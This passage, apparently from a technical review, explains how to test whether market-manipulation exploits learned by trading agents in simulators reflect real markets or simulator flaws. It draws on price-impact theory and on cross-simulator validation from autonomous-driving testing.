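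Coletta and colleagues' 2023 paper provides direct evidence that a simulator's wrong reaction can produce a learned exploit. They studied LOBGAN, a neural simulator that generates each new order from a few summary figures, including how far the waiting orders at the best prices lean toward buying. When they inserted immediate purchases, the price rose, then settled at about two-thirds of its peak, much like a real price. But large waiting buy orders moved the price even more, which they did not expect of a real market. This happened because the network relied too heavily on the balance of waiting orders.

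They then wrote a strategy to exploit this. It kept a buy order for 200 shares just below the highest bid and a much smaller sell order on the other side. The large order made demand look strong and the simulated price climbed, while the strategy gradually bought shares as some of its orders filled. After ten minutes it sold everything at once and made a profit. Another version also raised the price a lot, using immediate purchases, but lost its gains when it sold.

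A reinforcement learning agent found a similar method. It observed only its holdings and the spread, and it chose from a list of ways to place buy and sell orders. When it held many shares, it learned to support their value by placing a large buy order close to the best price. When it owed shares, it placed large sell orders that pushed the price down.

Coletta and colleagues regard these profits as a flaw in the simulator, but they did not try the strategies on a real market. A study they cite found that large waiting orders do move real prices, so the doubt is about how large the reaction should be. The hand-written strategy roughly broke even when the network was retrained with more information about the market. It lost a substantial amount against another version of the network, which used the balance of orders over a randomly chosen number of price levels. These results show that the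 profit depended on how the network used the balance of orders, but not how strongly real traders respond to that balance.

The 2022 test of the same type of simulator had shown no sign of this problem. An intervention test should therefore use the same kind of orders as the exploit.

### Giving the simulator a memory of past trades

Two other projects suggest that a simulator needs information about past trades for impact to fade. In *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive*, Bodor and Carlier (2025) built a neural simulator of the market for German government bond futures. They inserted a buy order equal to the average volume traded in five minutes, split into ten parts 30 seconds apart.

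When the network received only the number of waiting orders at each price, the price rose in a straight line and then stayed at its peak. The network then also received the trade imbalance, which measures how far recent trading has leaned toward buying or selling, over periods from 20 seconds to 15 minutes. This time, the price rose along a slightly flattening curve, then lost about 20% of its gain and settled around ten minutes after the last order.

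The improved network's peak impact grew with order size to the power 0.55, close to the square-root law's 0.5. This figure isn't directly comparable with the benchmark's exponents, because Bodor and Carlier varied the total size of the order, while Nigmatulin and colleagues followed the price through orders of one size. Bodor and Carlier also didn't use a blind run to separate the network's reaction from the mechanics of the book. They acknowledge that they can't verify the 20% fall without records of real metaorders, and it is smaller than the fall of a third to a half that Nigmatulin and colleagues use as their reference.

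Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, wrote the memory in by hand. Their simulator draws each event from probabilities measured in real data, given the spread and the balance of waiting orders at the best prices. In its original form, the impact of a metaorder grew in proportion to its size and never faded. They added a running total of past trades,

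φ = Σ G(age) · ε · √V, with G(age) = (1 + age/50)^(−3/2),

where V is the size of a trade, ε is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, and age is in seconds. A trade from 50 seconds ago counts for about 35% as much as one that has just happened. After net buying, φ is positive and the simulator multiplies the weight it gives to sales by e^(0.036φ). After net selling, it does the same for purchases. One fresh purchase of two units raises the weight on sales by about 5%, and many purchases in a row raise it much more.

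With this feedback, impact grew more slowly as the order progressed, and the price fell partway back afterward. Noble and colleagues chose the 0.036 to make the price follow a theoretical curve of that shape, so the result does not independently confirm that the simulator is realistic. They used theory because records of real metaorders are usually private. When they fitted the feedback to the sequence of real trades, they got a similar pattern with a longer memory.

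They then tried two trading strategies. One trades on an outside signal that partly predicts the price. Without the feedback, its profit kept rising as they let it hold more shares, but with the feedback, its profit leveled off or fell past a certain number of shares because its own trades used up its advantage.

The other strategy buys or sells when far more orders are waiting on one side of the market than on the other. Noble and colleagues left the feedback on for everyone else's trades and switched it on or off for the strategy's own. Switching it on lowered the strategy's profit, and the reduction grew with the number of shares the strategy could hold.

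Neither strategy is meant to manipulate the price, so the experiments don't show how the feedback would affect a pump and dump. An investigator could test this with the same switch. If a pump and dump makes money only when the simulator leaves the manipulator's trades out of φ, the profit depends on the price not falling back.

### Testing the reaction behind a particular exploit

An investigator can combine these methods into a test of one exploit.

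1. Record the exploit's orders and insert them as a fixed list, keeping their type, pace and size relative to trading volume.
2. Run matched pairs, with and without the orders, from many starting points. Where possible, repeat them with buying and selling reversed to cancel any drift.
3. Run the same test on a replay, which should show no reaction beyond the mechanics of the book. Then add a known reaction to the replay and check that the test recovers it.
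4. Hide the orders from the traders whose reaction matters. In Mizuta's market, for instance, the trend followers could receive the price history from a run without the program. If the price still kept rising after the program's buying slowed, trend following would not be the cause.
5. Compare the size, shape and duration of the reaction with real measurements, using a range of acceptable values chosen in advance.
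6. If the reaction falls outside that range, correct it and retrain the agent, since a new strategy may still exploit the corrected market.

The number of runs needed depends on how noisy the price is. Nigmatulin and colleagues use n = 9σ²/P² for each direction, where P is the impact to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the price change in a single run. To detect an impact of 5 basis points when σ is 50 basis points, an investigator needs 900 runs in each direction. The runs should also start from many different trading days. With fewer than five days, the benchmark's confidence intervals often looked precise but contained the full-sample value only 40% to 68% of the time.

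Real measurements for the fifth step are hard to get. Coletta and colleagues suggest that trading firms run strategies with known results through the simulator and check that the simulated profits are similar, but they note that academics can almost never do this. Paper trading, in which a program makes pretend trades at live prices, doesn't help either because, as Ardaiz and colleagues point out, it can't measure the impact of orders that never reach the market.

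Even complete records of metaorders would mostly cover institutions that want to trade without attracting attention. A manipulator running a pump and dump wants others to notice the rising price, so other traders may react differently. There is even less evidence about spoofing and wash trading, because researchers can't place illegal orders on a real exchange, and the cases that come to light are probably not typical. A simulator that reacts correctly to metaorders therefore gives much better evidence for an exploit that uses steady buying and selling than for one that depends on canceled orders.

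When nobody has measured the reaction, the investigator can calculate how strong it would have to be for the manipulator to break even. Suppose that in market B the price falls back by $2 after the manipulator buys 50,000 shares, before any followers arrive. The manipulator breaks even only if the followers buy 20,000 shares, which would lift the price by $2 again. An exchange can compare that number with what its own customers have done after other large purchases.

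## Checking whether the price-impact formula creates the profit

In some simulated markets, a formula moves the price after each order, and there is no order book and no traders who react. The choice of formula alone can determine whether manipulation is profitable. An investigator can often use a short calculation to check whether the formula allows dynamic arbitrage, a round trip whose expected profit is positive purely because the trader's own orders move the price.

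### Why permanent impact has to be linear

In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) worked out which formulas allow this. In their model, a trader who orders q shares when the quoted price is p pays p + P(q) per share, and the next quote is p + U(q) plus a random change. For a sale, q is negative. U is the permanent impact, while P also includes any temporary cost. In the main version of the model, neither function changes over time.

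They proved that if the trader can choose any order size and trade often enough, some round trip will have a positive expected profit unless U is linear, U(q) = λq. The proof assumes that other traders' net orders are zero or normally distributed. P does not have to be linear.

Under a square-root rule, for example, splitting an order increases its total effect on the price. A trader can therefore buy in small orders and sell in large ones, which push the price down less than the buying pushed it up. If large orders had a more than proportional effect, the trader would do the reverse.

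Suppose a price starts at 100, and a trader buys 1 unit in each of four steps and then sells 2 units in each of two more. Each trade executes at the current price plus 0.05 times its size, counting sales as negative, and then moves the price. The table shows the execution prices under three formulas. In the first two columns, each trade moves the price permanently, by 0.1 times the square root of its size in the first and by 0.1 times its size in the second. The third column uses the square-root formula, but half of the accumulated impact disappears before each new trade.

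| Trade | Square root, permanent | Linear, permanent | Square root, halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 | 100.05 | 100.05 | 100.05 |
| Buy 1 | 100.15 | 100.15 | 100.10 |
| Buy 1 | 100.25 | 100.25 | 100.125 |
| Buy 1 | 100.35 | 100.35 | 100.138 |
| Sell 2 | 100.30 | 100.30 | 99.994 |
| Sell 2 | 100.159 | 100.10 | 99.876 |
| Total paid | 400.80 | 400.80 | 400.41 |
| Total received | 400.92 | 400.80 | 399.74 |
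| Profit | +0.12 | 0 | −0.67 |

With permanent square-root impact, the purchases raise the price by 0.40 but the sales lower it by only 0.28. With linear impact, the purchases raise it by 0.40 and the sales lower it by the same amount.

The profit of 0.12 grows quickly with the number of trades. With ten times as many trades of the same sizes, 40 purchases and 20 sales, it is 22.26, or 190 times as much, because each new purchase raises the price of everything the trader already holds. Huberman and Stanzl show that the expected profit of such schemes grows with the square of the number of trades, while its standard deviation grows more slowly. With enough trades, a trader could therefore make the profit as large as desired relative to the risk, which they call quasi-arbitrage. An optimizer in a simulator with this kind of formula can keep increasing its profit by trading more, until it reaches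 some other limit.

Linear impact gives exactly zero here because the trader pays 0.05 on each unit, half of the 0.1 by which the price moves. The cost of any sequence of trades, relative to the starting price, is then (λ/2)(q₁ + q₂ + … )², and the sum is zero for every round trip. Huberman and Stanzl proved that linear permanent impact is safe whenever P(q) is at least half of U(q). A programmer can break this condition without noticing by filling each order at the old price and moving the price afterward. A trader could then buy 1 unit at 100 and sell it at 100.10.

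Linear impact can also create a profit if its strength changes predictably. In one of their examples, the impact coefficient is 1 in the first two periods and 0 in the third. A trader who buys q units in each of the first two periods and sells them all in the third has an expected profit of q².

### When impact fades

Fading turned the profit in the example into a loss of 0.67, but that does not prove that every schedule loses money. Under the same halving formula, a trader can buy 0.1 units at 100.005. The purchase moves the price by 0.1 × √0.1 = 0.032, and half of that remains at the next step, so the trader can sell at 100.011. The gain is only 0.0006, but the trader can repeat it. The gain exists because the square root of a small number is much larger than the number, so a tiny order moves the price by far more than it costs to execute.

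Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, studied how the shape of impact and its rate of fading have to fit together. In this framework, the price at time t is the starting price, plus random changes, plus

∫ f(v_s) · G(t − s) ds,

where v_s is how fast the trader was buying at an earlier time s, f is the immediate effect on the price, and G is the fraction of it that remains. Gatheral showed that exponential fading, such as losing half in each step, is compatible only with linear f. Over a period much shorter than the half-life, hardly any impact disappears, so a trader can exploit a non-linear f almost as if the impact were permanent.

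Square-root impact can avoid this problem if it fades as a power of time, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If f(v) is proportional to v^δ and G(τ) to τ^(−γ), with γ below 1, ruling out dynamic arbitrage requires

γ + δ ≥ 1.

The condition follows from a simple schedule in which the trader buys slowly for a long time and then sells everything in a burst that lasts a small fraction ε of that time. As ε becomes small, the expected cost is proportional to

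ε^(1 − δ − γ) − (1 − γ).

The first term is the cost of selling quickly, and the second is the gain from selling at a price that the slow purchases have raised. If γ + δ is less than 1, the first term shrinks toward zero as the burst gets shorter, and the trader makes a profit. To rule out this profit, square-root impact (δ = 0.5) must fade at least as fast as 1/√τ. This condition comes from one kind of schedule, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that every other schedule loses money.

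### A learner in a market with non-linear impact

The market in which Tsaknaki and colleagues trained their learner in July 2026 is far from meeting this condition. An order for v units moves the price permanently by θv^δ, with δ = 0.1, and the trader pays κv per unit on top of the current price. An order for 15 units, the largest allowed, moves the price only 31% more than an order for 1 unit, so the total price move depends much more on the number of orders than on their size.

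The trader has T = 21 steps and must finish with no holding. In the pump and dump that Tsaknaki and colleagues analyze, the trader buys α units in each of the first n steps and sells the total in equal parts over the rest. The expected profit is Aα^(1+δ) − Bα², where

A = (nθ/2) · [n + 1 − (T − n − 1) · (n/(T − n))^δ],

B = κ · [n + n²/(T − n)].

A measures the gain from moving the price, and B the cost of the extra amount paid on each trade. For a given n, the best order size is

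α = [(1 + δ)A / (2B)]^(1/(1−δ)).

With their values of θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, trying every n shows that the best choice is to buy 0.18 units in each of 18 steps and then sell 1.1 units in each of the last 3. The expected profit is 0.00104.

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained their learner, a neural network, on 500 episodes. Its inputs are the time, the price and its own holding, and its output is how much to trade. They compared it with this pump and dump and with a general optimizer that was given the true formula and could vary every trade. The table gives average profits over 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths, with p-values in brackets. A p-value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

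| Volatility per step | Pump and dump | General optimizer | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 32 (0.48) | 48 (0.58) | 11 (0.40) |
| 0.003 | 14 (0.07) | 25 (0.11) | 5 (0.01) |
| 0.002 | 13 (0.01) | 23 (0.02) | 5 (0.001) |

No method earned a statistically significant profit at the highest volatility, which Tsaknaki and colleagues calibrated to real data. The learner's profit was significant at both lower levels. The paper also describes the pump and dump's profit as significant at the middle level, but the p-value is 0.07. The learner's profit was smaller than the other methods' but much less variable, which is why it passed the test.

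They also tested an optimizer that first had to estimate the formula from simulated metaorders. With 500 metaorders at the highest volatility, it estimated δ at 0.99, with a standard error of 1.88, when the true value was 0.1. It lost an average of 0.59, hundreds of times what the best pump and dump could expect to earn. With 5,000 metaorders at the middle volatility, it roughly broke even. They also call that result significant, but only 5% of the 100 repetitions were significant, about as many as chance would produce. A manipulator who knows that a profitable round trip exists may therefore still lose money by getting the formula wrong.

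A fixed schedule has the same expected profit at every volatility, and only the noise around it changes, so the result at high volatility does not mean that the profit disappears there. At a volatility of 0.0168, the standard deviation of the pump and dump's profit is about 140 times its expected value, so a test would need roughly 75,000 runs to have an even chance of a significant result.

The calibration is also doubtful. Tsaknaki and colleagues took Microsoft's daily volatility and scaled it to 0.39 of a day, the average duration of a metaorder in an earlier study. The result is the volatility over a whole metaorder, but their model applies it at each of the 21 steps. Spread over 21 steps, it would be 0.0168/√21, or about 0.0037 per step, which is close to the middle level where the learner succeeded. This match doesn't make the middle level realistic, because they set θ and κ in proportion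 to the same whole-metaorder volatility.

The reward formula is also a problem. The printed reward for each step is Sv − κv², where S is the price and v is the number of units bought, so a purchase adds its price to the trader's score, although in reality the trader pays it. The actual cash flow has a minus sign in front of Sv and uses the price before the trade. In an appendix, Tsaknaki and colleagues report that when they trained with the sign reversed, the learner sold first and bought back at the end.

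The formula treats purchases and sales alike, so a trader in this market can profit by buying first or by selling first. But Tsaknaki and colleagues link the learner's preference for buying to the form of the reward. The last step has to close the position, so a program that had merely learned to keep buying would also produce something that looks like a pump and dump. The test profits are in cash, so the learned schedule does make money in the model, but it's less clear that the program learned it by discovering how its orders affect the price. Retraining under linear impact with the exact cash flow as the reward would be a useful control, since no round trip can profit there and the learner should stop trading.

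Tsaknaki and colleagues assumed the exponent of 0.1 rather than measuring it. Using 0.5 instead cuts the expected profit of the best pump and dump by 95%. Much of that drop occurs because the orders are mostly smaller than one unit, and for such orders a higher exponent also weakens impact. Raising θ so that an order for 0.2 units moves the price as much as before reduces the drop to about 30%. The exact exponent therefore matters less than the assumption that impact never fades.

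### What metaorders do to real prices

Evidence from real markets comes mainly from metaorders. Under the square-root law, a metaorder for Q shares moves the price on average by

I = Yσ√(Q/V),

where V is the day's trading volume, σ is the stock's daily volatility and Y is a constant not far from 1. If Y is 1, buying 1% of a day's volume raises the price by a tenth of its daily volatility, and buying 4% raises it by a fifth.

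Most studies of the law relied on private records from particular funds, which may not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, instead used the records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated an account's consecutive market orders (orders that trade immediately) in the same direction as a single metaorder, and estimated the exponent for each stock with more than 100,000 metaorders. The exchange updated its trading system in 2015, so they counted each stock's records before and after the change as separate data points, for a total of 2,299.

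The exponents averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Sato and Kanazawa tested whether this differed from 0.5 by simulating prices that followed an exponent of exactly 0.5 and analyzing them in the same way. The simulated exponents also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. The shortfall from 0.5 is therefore a bias in the method, and sampling error accounts for most of the variation between stocks.

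The exponent was also similar for different traders. It averaged 0.493 among the 1,293 most active accounts. The simulated accounts averaged 0.521, so the same correction for bias would give about 0.47, which is a looser fit with an exact square root.

The survey also contradicted two theories in which the exponent depends on how traders split their orders. One ties it to how quickly metaorders become rarer as their total size grows, and the other to how quickly they become rarer as the number of pieces grows. Both rates vary between stocks, so if either theory were right, the impact exponent would vary with the corresponding rate. Sato and Kanazawa found no correlation with either.

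The survey is strong evidence for the square-root formula, at least in Tokyo, but it measures the price change only from the start of a metaorder to its end. It doesn't show how much of the change remains afterward, which a manipulator needs to know.

### From whole metaorders to single trades

Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, used the same exchange's records to study the pieces of each metaorder. They found that after i pieces of size q, the price has moved in proportion to

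√q · (√(i + i₀) − √i₀),

with i₀ equal to about 4. The fit is good up to about 50 pieces, after which the impact levels off. They explain the formula with two effects. Each piece has an impact proportional to the square root of its own size, and that impact then fades in proportion to one over the square root of the time since the trade.

The fading is essential, because without it impact would be proportional to the number of pieces. Suppose a metaorder is split into equal pieces traded at regular intervals, each with an initial impact of 1. With fading, the total impact is 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + …, which comes to 18.6 for 100 pieces and 38.6 for 400. Quadrupling the number of pieces roughly doubles the impact, which matches the square-root law.

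A modeler who takes the square-root formula from studies of metaorders and uses it as the permanent impact of each trade therefore departs from the empirical law. The simulator would exaggerate the impact of any order split into many pieces and would contain the dynamic arbitrage that Huberman and Stanzl described.

The square-root law could also hold if the impact of each trade depended on how much the trader already held. Suppose the price is always 100 plus 0.1 times the square root of the trader's holding. The first unit moves the price by 0.1, and the next three units together move it by another 0.1. This impact is permanent and non-linear, but selling everything brings the price back to 100, and the trader earns nothing if each small part of an order executes at the current price. However, other traders would have to adjust the price according to this trader's total holding, which they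 can't see in an anonymous market.

The formula that Maitrier and colleagues propose has δ and γ both equal to 0.5, which puts it exactly on Gatheral's limit. Their best estimate of γ was 0.48, which lowers the sum to 0.98 and in theory allows dynamic arbitrage. But when a trader buys slowly and sells fast, the cost formula above turns negative only if the sale takes less than a hundred-trillionth of the time spent buying. After buying for a year, the trader would have to sell everything within about 0.2 microseconds. A formula can therefore fail the mathematical test even when no trader could exploit it this way in practice.

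### Competing explanations of the square root

Researchers disagree about why the square-root law holds, and their explanations have different implications for manipulators. Maitrier and colleagues believe that impact is essentially mechanical: it depends on how much people trade, not on what they know. They shuffled the account labels in the Tokyo records and built artificial metaorders from different people's trades. These followed the same law as the real ones.

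Their explanation is that the number of people willing to sell increases steadily as the price rises. If that number grows in proportion to the distance x from the current price, the number of shares available up to that distance is Γx²/2, where Γ measures how fast supply grows. A buyer of q shares therefore has to push the price up by √(2q/Γ) to find enough sellers. Market makers may fill the order at first, but they pass the shares on to one another until they reach a final seller.

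The shuffling is less decisive than it looks because it leaves the sequence of purchases and sales intact. Real metaorders make purchases cluster, so an artificial metaorder of consecutive purchases will often fall in a period when real ones were pushing the price up. Maitrier and colleagues also point out an unsolved problem. If impact fades as fast as they estimate, prices should tend to reverse predictably, but real prices don't.

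In informational theories, the price moves because others suspect that the buyer knows something. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) describes two of them. The first, by J. Doyne Farmer, Austin Gerig and colleagues, is among the theories that the Tokyo survey contradicted. It assumes that the average price a buyer pays equals the price that remains after the metaorder ends. On a square-root path, the average price paid is two-thirds of the way to the peak, so a third of the impact should fade. In the second, by Louis Saddier and Matteo Marsili, a market maker gradually infers from the trades whether an informed buyer is present, and the price follows the market maker's belief.

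If impact is mechanical, a manipulator with no information can move the price as much as anyone else, but the effect soon fades. If it is informational, the manipulator has to look informed, and the price may stay up until others realize they were not. The second case seems more favorable to a pump and dump, although neither produces the permanent square-root impact that makes the simple formula profitable.

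*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) derives the law from the fact that past price changes barely help to predict later ones. Let x be the actual price change in each period, y the change that would have occurred without a particular trader, and j = x − y the trader's impact. Bonart assumes that neither x nor y can be predicted from its own past, because other traders would exploit any pattern until it disappeared. If the trader's orders are unrelated to y, successive values of j must be uncorrelated. Uncorrelated changes add up like a random walk, whose typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps. The typical impact of n trades is therefore proportional to √n.

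On this view, the market adapts to how each participant trades, so impact doesn't follow a fixed formula. Bonart concludes that a fixed impact law may allow a manipulation that is profitable on paper but that no one can carry out, because the law changes once someone starts trading that way. This is a reason to distrust exploits that depend on a formula, but only when they involve steady, long-running trading, since Bonart excludes abrupt interventions. In a follow-up, *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026), Bonart defends the assumption that markets adapt on similar grounds, noting that they don't have to adjust quickly when a trader enters or leaves. A manipulator who acts only once could therefore be gone before the market adapts.

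Bouchaud and colleagues replied in October 2026. Their main objection is that Bonart's argument determines how much a trader's impact varies, while the square-root law describes its average. For example, a random walk tends to stray further from its start over time, but its average change is zero. They also construct a market in which prices are unpredictable but a single metaorder has an impact proportional to Q^(3/4), because nobody notices it among the other trades. Doubling such an order raises its impact by 68%, compared with 41% under the square-root law.

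They argue that for impact to follow a square root, market participants would have to work out which trades belong together, even though trading is anonymous. By one of their estimates, it would take about a million trades to detect, from the pattern of purchases and sales alone, a metaorder that makes up 1% of trading. They add that if prices were strictly unpredictable, the permanent part of impact would be as large as the peak, whereas the impact of uninformed trades fades almost to zero.

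Bouchaud and colleagues prefer an argument based on volume. Suppose M equal and independent metaorders make up a day's trading. If each moves the price by Yσ(1/M)^δ, together they contribute Y²σ²M^(1−2δ) to the day's variance. If Y and the metaorders' share of the variance are the same whether M is 10 or 1,000, δ must be 0.5. Bouchaud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain why the share should stay the same.

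Their objection about averages seems right, since Bonart needs an extra assumption to get from typical fluctuations to the average impact of a metaorder. Bonart's theory can be tested directly. On one reading of it, a metaorder that comes long after the trader's previous one should not follow the square-root law. Bouchaud and colleagues say that this prediction appears to conflict with data from their investment firm, Capital Fund Management, but that they are re-examining the question.

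### Applying this to an exploit

An investigator can replace the price-impact formula with linear impact as a control. The linear coefficient should give the same impact as the original formula at the exploit's typical order size, so that the test changes the shape of impact more than its strength. The trader should also pay at least half of the permanent impact on each trade, so that no round trip can profit from the formula alone. Any remaining profit must then come from something else, such as the followers in market B, where impact was already linear. If the profit disappears even after retraining, it probably depended on the original formula's shape.

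Another useful check is to run the exploit under a square-root formula in which each trade's impact fades as one over the square root of time. An exploit that works only when impact is permanent relies on the part of the simulator's formula with the least support from real metaorders.

The size and duration of the trades also matter. Most of the metaorders that Maitrier and colleagues studied made up between 0.1% and 1% of a day's volume, and even the large ones typically took about 90 minutes. They provide little support for a formula in a simulation like that of Zhou and colleagues, where each manipulation cycle takes more than 200 days. These cycles vanished under linear impact in the simplified model. The impact of very small orders is also uncertain. In a model by Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2018), impact is linear for very small metaorders and follows the square root only for larger ones.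 If real impact behaves this way, the profit from buying and selling 0.1 units could disappear, because it depends on the steep beginning of the square-root curve.

Huberman and Stanzl applied similar reasoning to several published studies that had fitted non-linear price-impact formulas to real trades. Taken literally, the formulas implied that anyone could manipulate the market at a profit. Huberman and Stanzl concluded that the studies might have wrongly assumed, for example, that impact does not vary over time or that the immediate and permanent effects are the same. An investigator should treat a learned exploit the same way. If the impact formula alone predicts the profit, the exploit is evidence about the formula, not the market, until someone has confirmed the formula for orders of that size over that length of time.

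## Repeating the exploit in a second simulator

An exploit can pass every earlier check and still depend on a mistake that affects every version of its simulator. One way to look for such a mistake is to repeat the exploit in a simulator built by other people. If it works there too, an error found only in the first simulator can't fully explain it.

Researchers have developed this check furthest in testing automated driving. They use search programs to find situations where a driving system fails, such as an awkward series of bends or a pedestrian who steps out at a bad moment. The search scores each situation by how close the car comes to an accident, so it can exploit errors in the simulator just as a trading agent can.

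Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians ahead by running the same search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. It found dangerous situations in both simulators, but a situation found in one often had a different result in the other. Only one pattern held in both: the system was likely to miss pedestrians when the car was going faster than 72 km/h. The general weakness carried over better than the individual situations did, so an investigator should look for both in the second simulator.

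*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) calls a failure simulator-agnostic if the same system also fails the same test in a different simulator with equivalent capabilities. Equivalent capabilities matter for markets because a simulator without an order book can't represent spoofing.

### Tests that change their result when repeated

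Before comparing two simulators, an investigator needs to know how often each gives different results when the same test is repeated. Many driving simulators can give different results across runs with the same seed, even though those runs should be identical.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated randomly generated tests in five combinations of simulator and driving system. Between 1% and 74% of the tests passed on some runs and failed on others, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. In one test, the car hit a cyclist in one run and avoided the cyclist in another, and both runs looked realistic. In another test, the car usually drove normally but once veered off the road, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building.

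Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 scenarios ten times each in the simulator CARLA. The safety violations changed between runs in 96 of the scenarios (43.6%). In a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, they changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, though the driving system and the scenarios were also different. In 217 of the CARLA scenarios, two runs diverged within the first three sensor readings, which suggests that the cause is usually how the simulator sets up the scene. Small differences then grow, and in one scenario they determined whether another car cut in ahead of the tested car and caused a severe collision or stayed behind and caused a milder one.

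CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) warns that such engines are seldom deterministic. They run many tasks in parallel, and the order in which the tasks finish can vary. The system under test can also cause variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a deterministic elevator simulator whose results still vary because the program that assigns the elevators uses a randomized search.

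If an exploit succeeds in 80% of runs in each of two simulators, a single run in each will give conflicting results 32% of the time, even though the simulators are equally vulnerable. Requiring five successes in five runs would reject the exploit 67% of the time. Repeating the exploit until it works can instead lead the investigator to accept a fluke. An exploit that succeeds by a fluke in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. The investigator should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and compare success rates.

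### Searching in several simulators at once

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) searched for failures separately in two simulators, ran each search's tests in the other simulator, and merged the results. Their method, called digital siblings, reports a failure only when it appears in both simulators. They used it to predict when a lane-keeping program would fail in a third simulator, a software replica of a real electric car at 1:16 scale. Together, the two simulators predicted these failures better than either one alone. The replica stood in for the physical car, so the study did not test the predictions on a real road.

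A separate search in each simulator can waste much of its time on failures that occur only there. MultiSim, the method that Sorokin and colleagues propose, runs every test in two simulators during the search. Each test is a road, which the program describes by the lengths and angles of its segments. The search prefers roads on which

- the car strays far from the center of its lane in each simulator;
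- the distance it strays is similar in both simulators;
- the shape differs from roads the search has already tried.

A road counts as a failure if the car strays more than 2.2 meters from the center of the lane in both simulators.

The MultiSim study tested three neural networks that steer a car (DAVE-2, ViT and TCP) in three simulators (BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity). After each search for failures, it ran a sample of them five times each in the simulator that the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if the car failed all five times. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator.

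"Valid" here means that three simulators gave the same result. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three reveals a true defect in the driving system, but their experiment doesn't test this because nobody drove these roads in a real car.

The comparison with one simulator also favors MultiSim. A failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in both of the other simulators, in ten runs out of ten. A MultiSim failure had already occurred in two simulators, so it had to recur only in the third. Part of the gap between 47% and 70% therefore comes from filtering out failures before counting. Digital siblings also filters failures through two simulators, so it is a fairer comparison, and MultiSim's advantage over it is only five percentage points.

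The averages also hide large differences.

| Simulators in the search | Simulator for confirmation | Driving program | Valid failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG and Donkey | Udacity | DAVE-2 | 99% |
| BeamNG and Donkey | Udacity | ViT | 98% |
| BeamNG and Donkey | Udacity | TCP | about 25% |
| BeamNG and Udacity | Donkey | DAVE-2 | 55% |
| BeamNG and Udacity | Donkey | TCP | 80% |

The 99% is weaker evidence than it looks because Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so an error in one could easily recur in the other. The car in Udacity also can't steer as sharply as in the other two simulators, and almost any failure will recur in a simulator where cars leave the road easily. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the limited steering may explain why Udacity produced so many failures of its own and appeared so reliable for confirming failures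 found elsewhere.

A control test can detect this problem. The investigator takes difficult roads that the car completed safely in the first two simulators and runs them in the third. If the car often fails there, a failure in the third simulator is weak evidence of a real vulnerability. For markets, the investigator can run harmless strategies in the second simulator. If most of them make money, a profit from the exploit is weak confirmation.

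Disagreement between simulators can be misleading too. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, and it mostly picked roads where the car barely passed or barely failed. On those roads, a difference of a few centimeters can change the verdict even if the simulators agree closely about how the car drives. An investigator studying a market exploit should therefore compare profits at several order sizes rather than only check whether one version makes money.

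### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

Detailed simulators are slow, and a search may need many thousands of runs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, introduced a way to search for failures in a faster, less detailed simulator first and then carry them over to a detailed one. They used reinforcement learning to control a pedestrian and the errors in a car's sensors, looking for the most likely way for the car and pedestrian to collide.

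Once the agent had caused a collision in the less detailed simulator, Koren and colleagues replayed its actions in the more detailed one. They began training ten steps before the end of the recording, so the agent had to learn only the last moments before the collision. Each time it found a collision, they moved the starting point back four steps. If it found none from five starting points in a row, they rejected the original collision as spurious.

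In one experiment, the simpler simulator rounded every quantity to one decimal place. The agent needed 46,800 steps to find a collision in the detailed simulator without a recording from the simpler one, and 13,320 with it. In another experiment, the detailed simulator had a much more elaborate model of the car's sensors, and the recording cut the steps from 135,000 to 6,330. The searches in the simpler simulator took 57,200 and 100,000 steps, so the method saves time only if those steps are much faster.

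Because the agent keeps learning, the collision it finds in the detailed simulator may differ from the original. Further learning helps find a weakness that takes a slightly different form, but it doesn't show that the original actions would work. An investigator can run the frozen exploit first and retrain it afterward, as in a removal test. Koren and colleagues also warn that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in the less detailed one, and starting from the less detailed simulator's failures could make those failures harder to find.

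In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) describe a method that chooses, for each test, between a detailed simulator and one that needs less computation. To learn where the two agree, they ran 592 scenarios in both. They tested two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, each with its own pair of simulators. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator was CARLA, which models the car's laser sensor. The other gave the system the true positions of all obstacles and used simpler physics.

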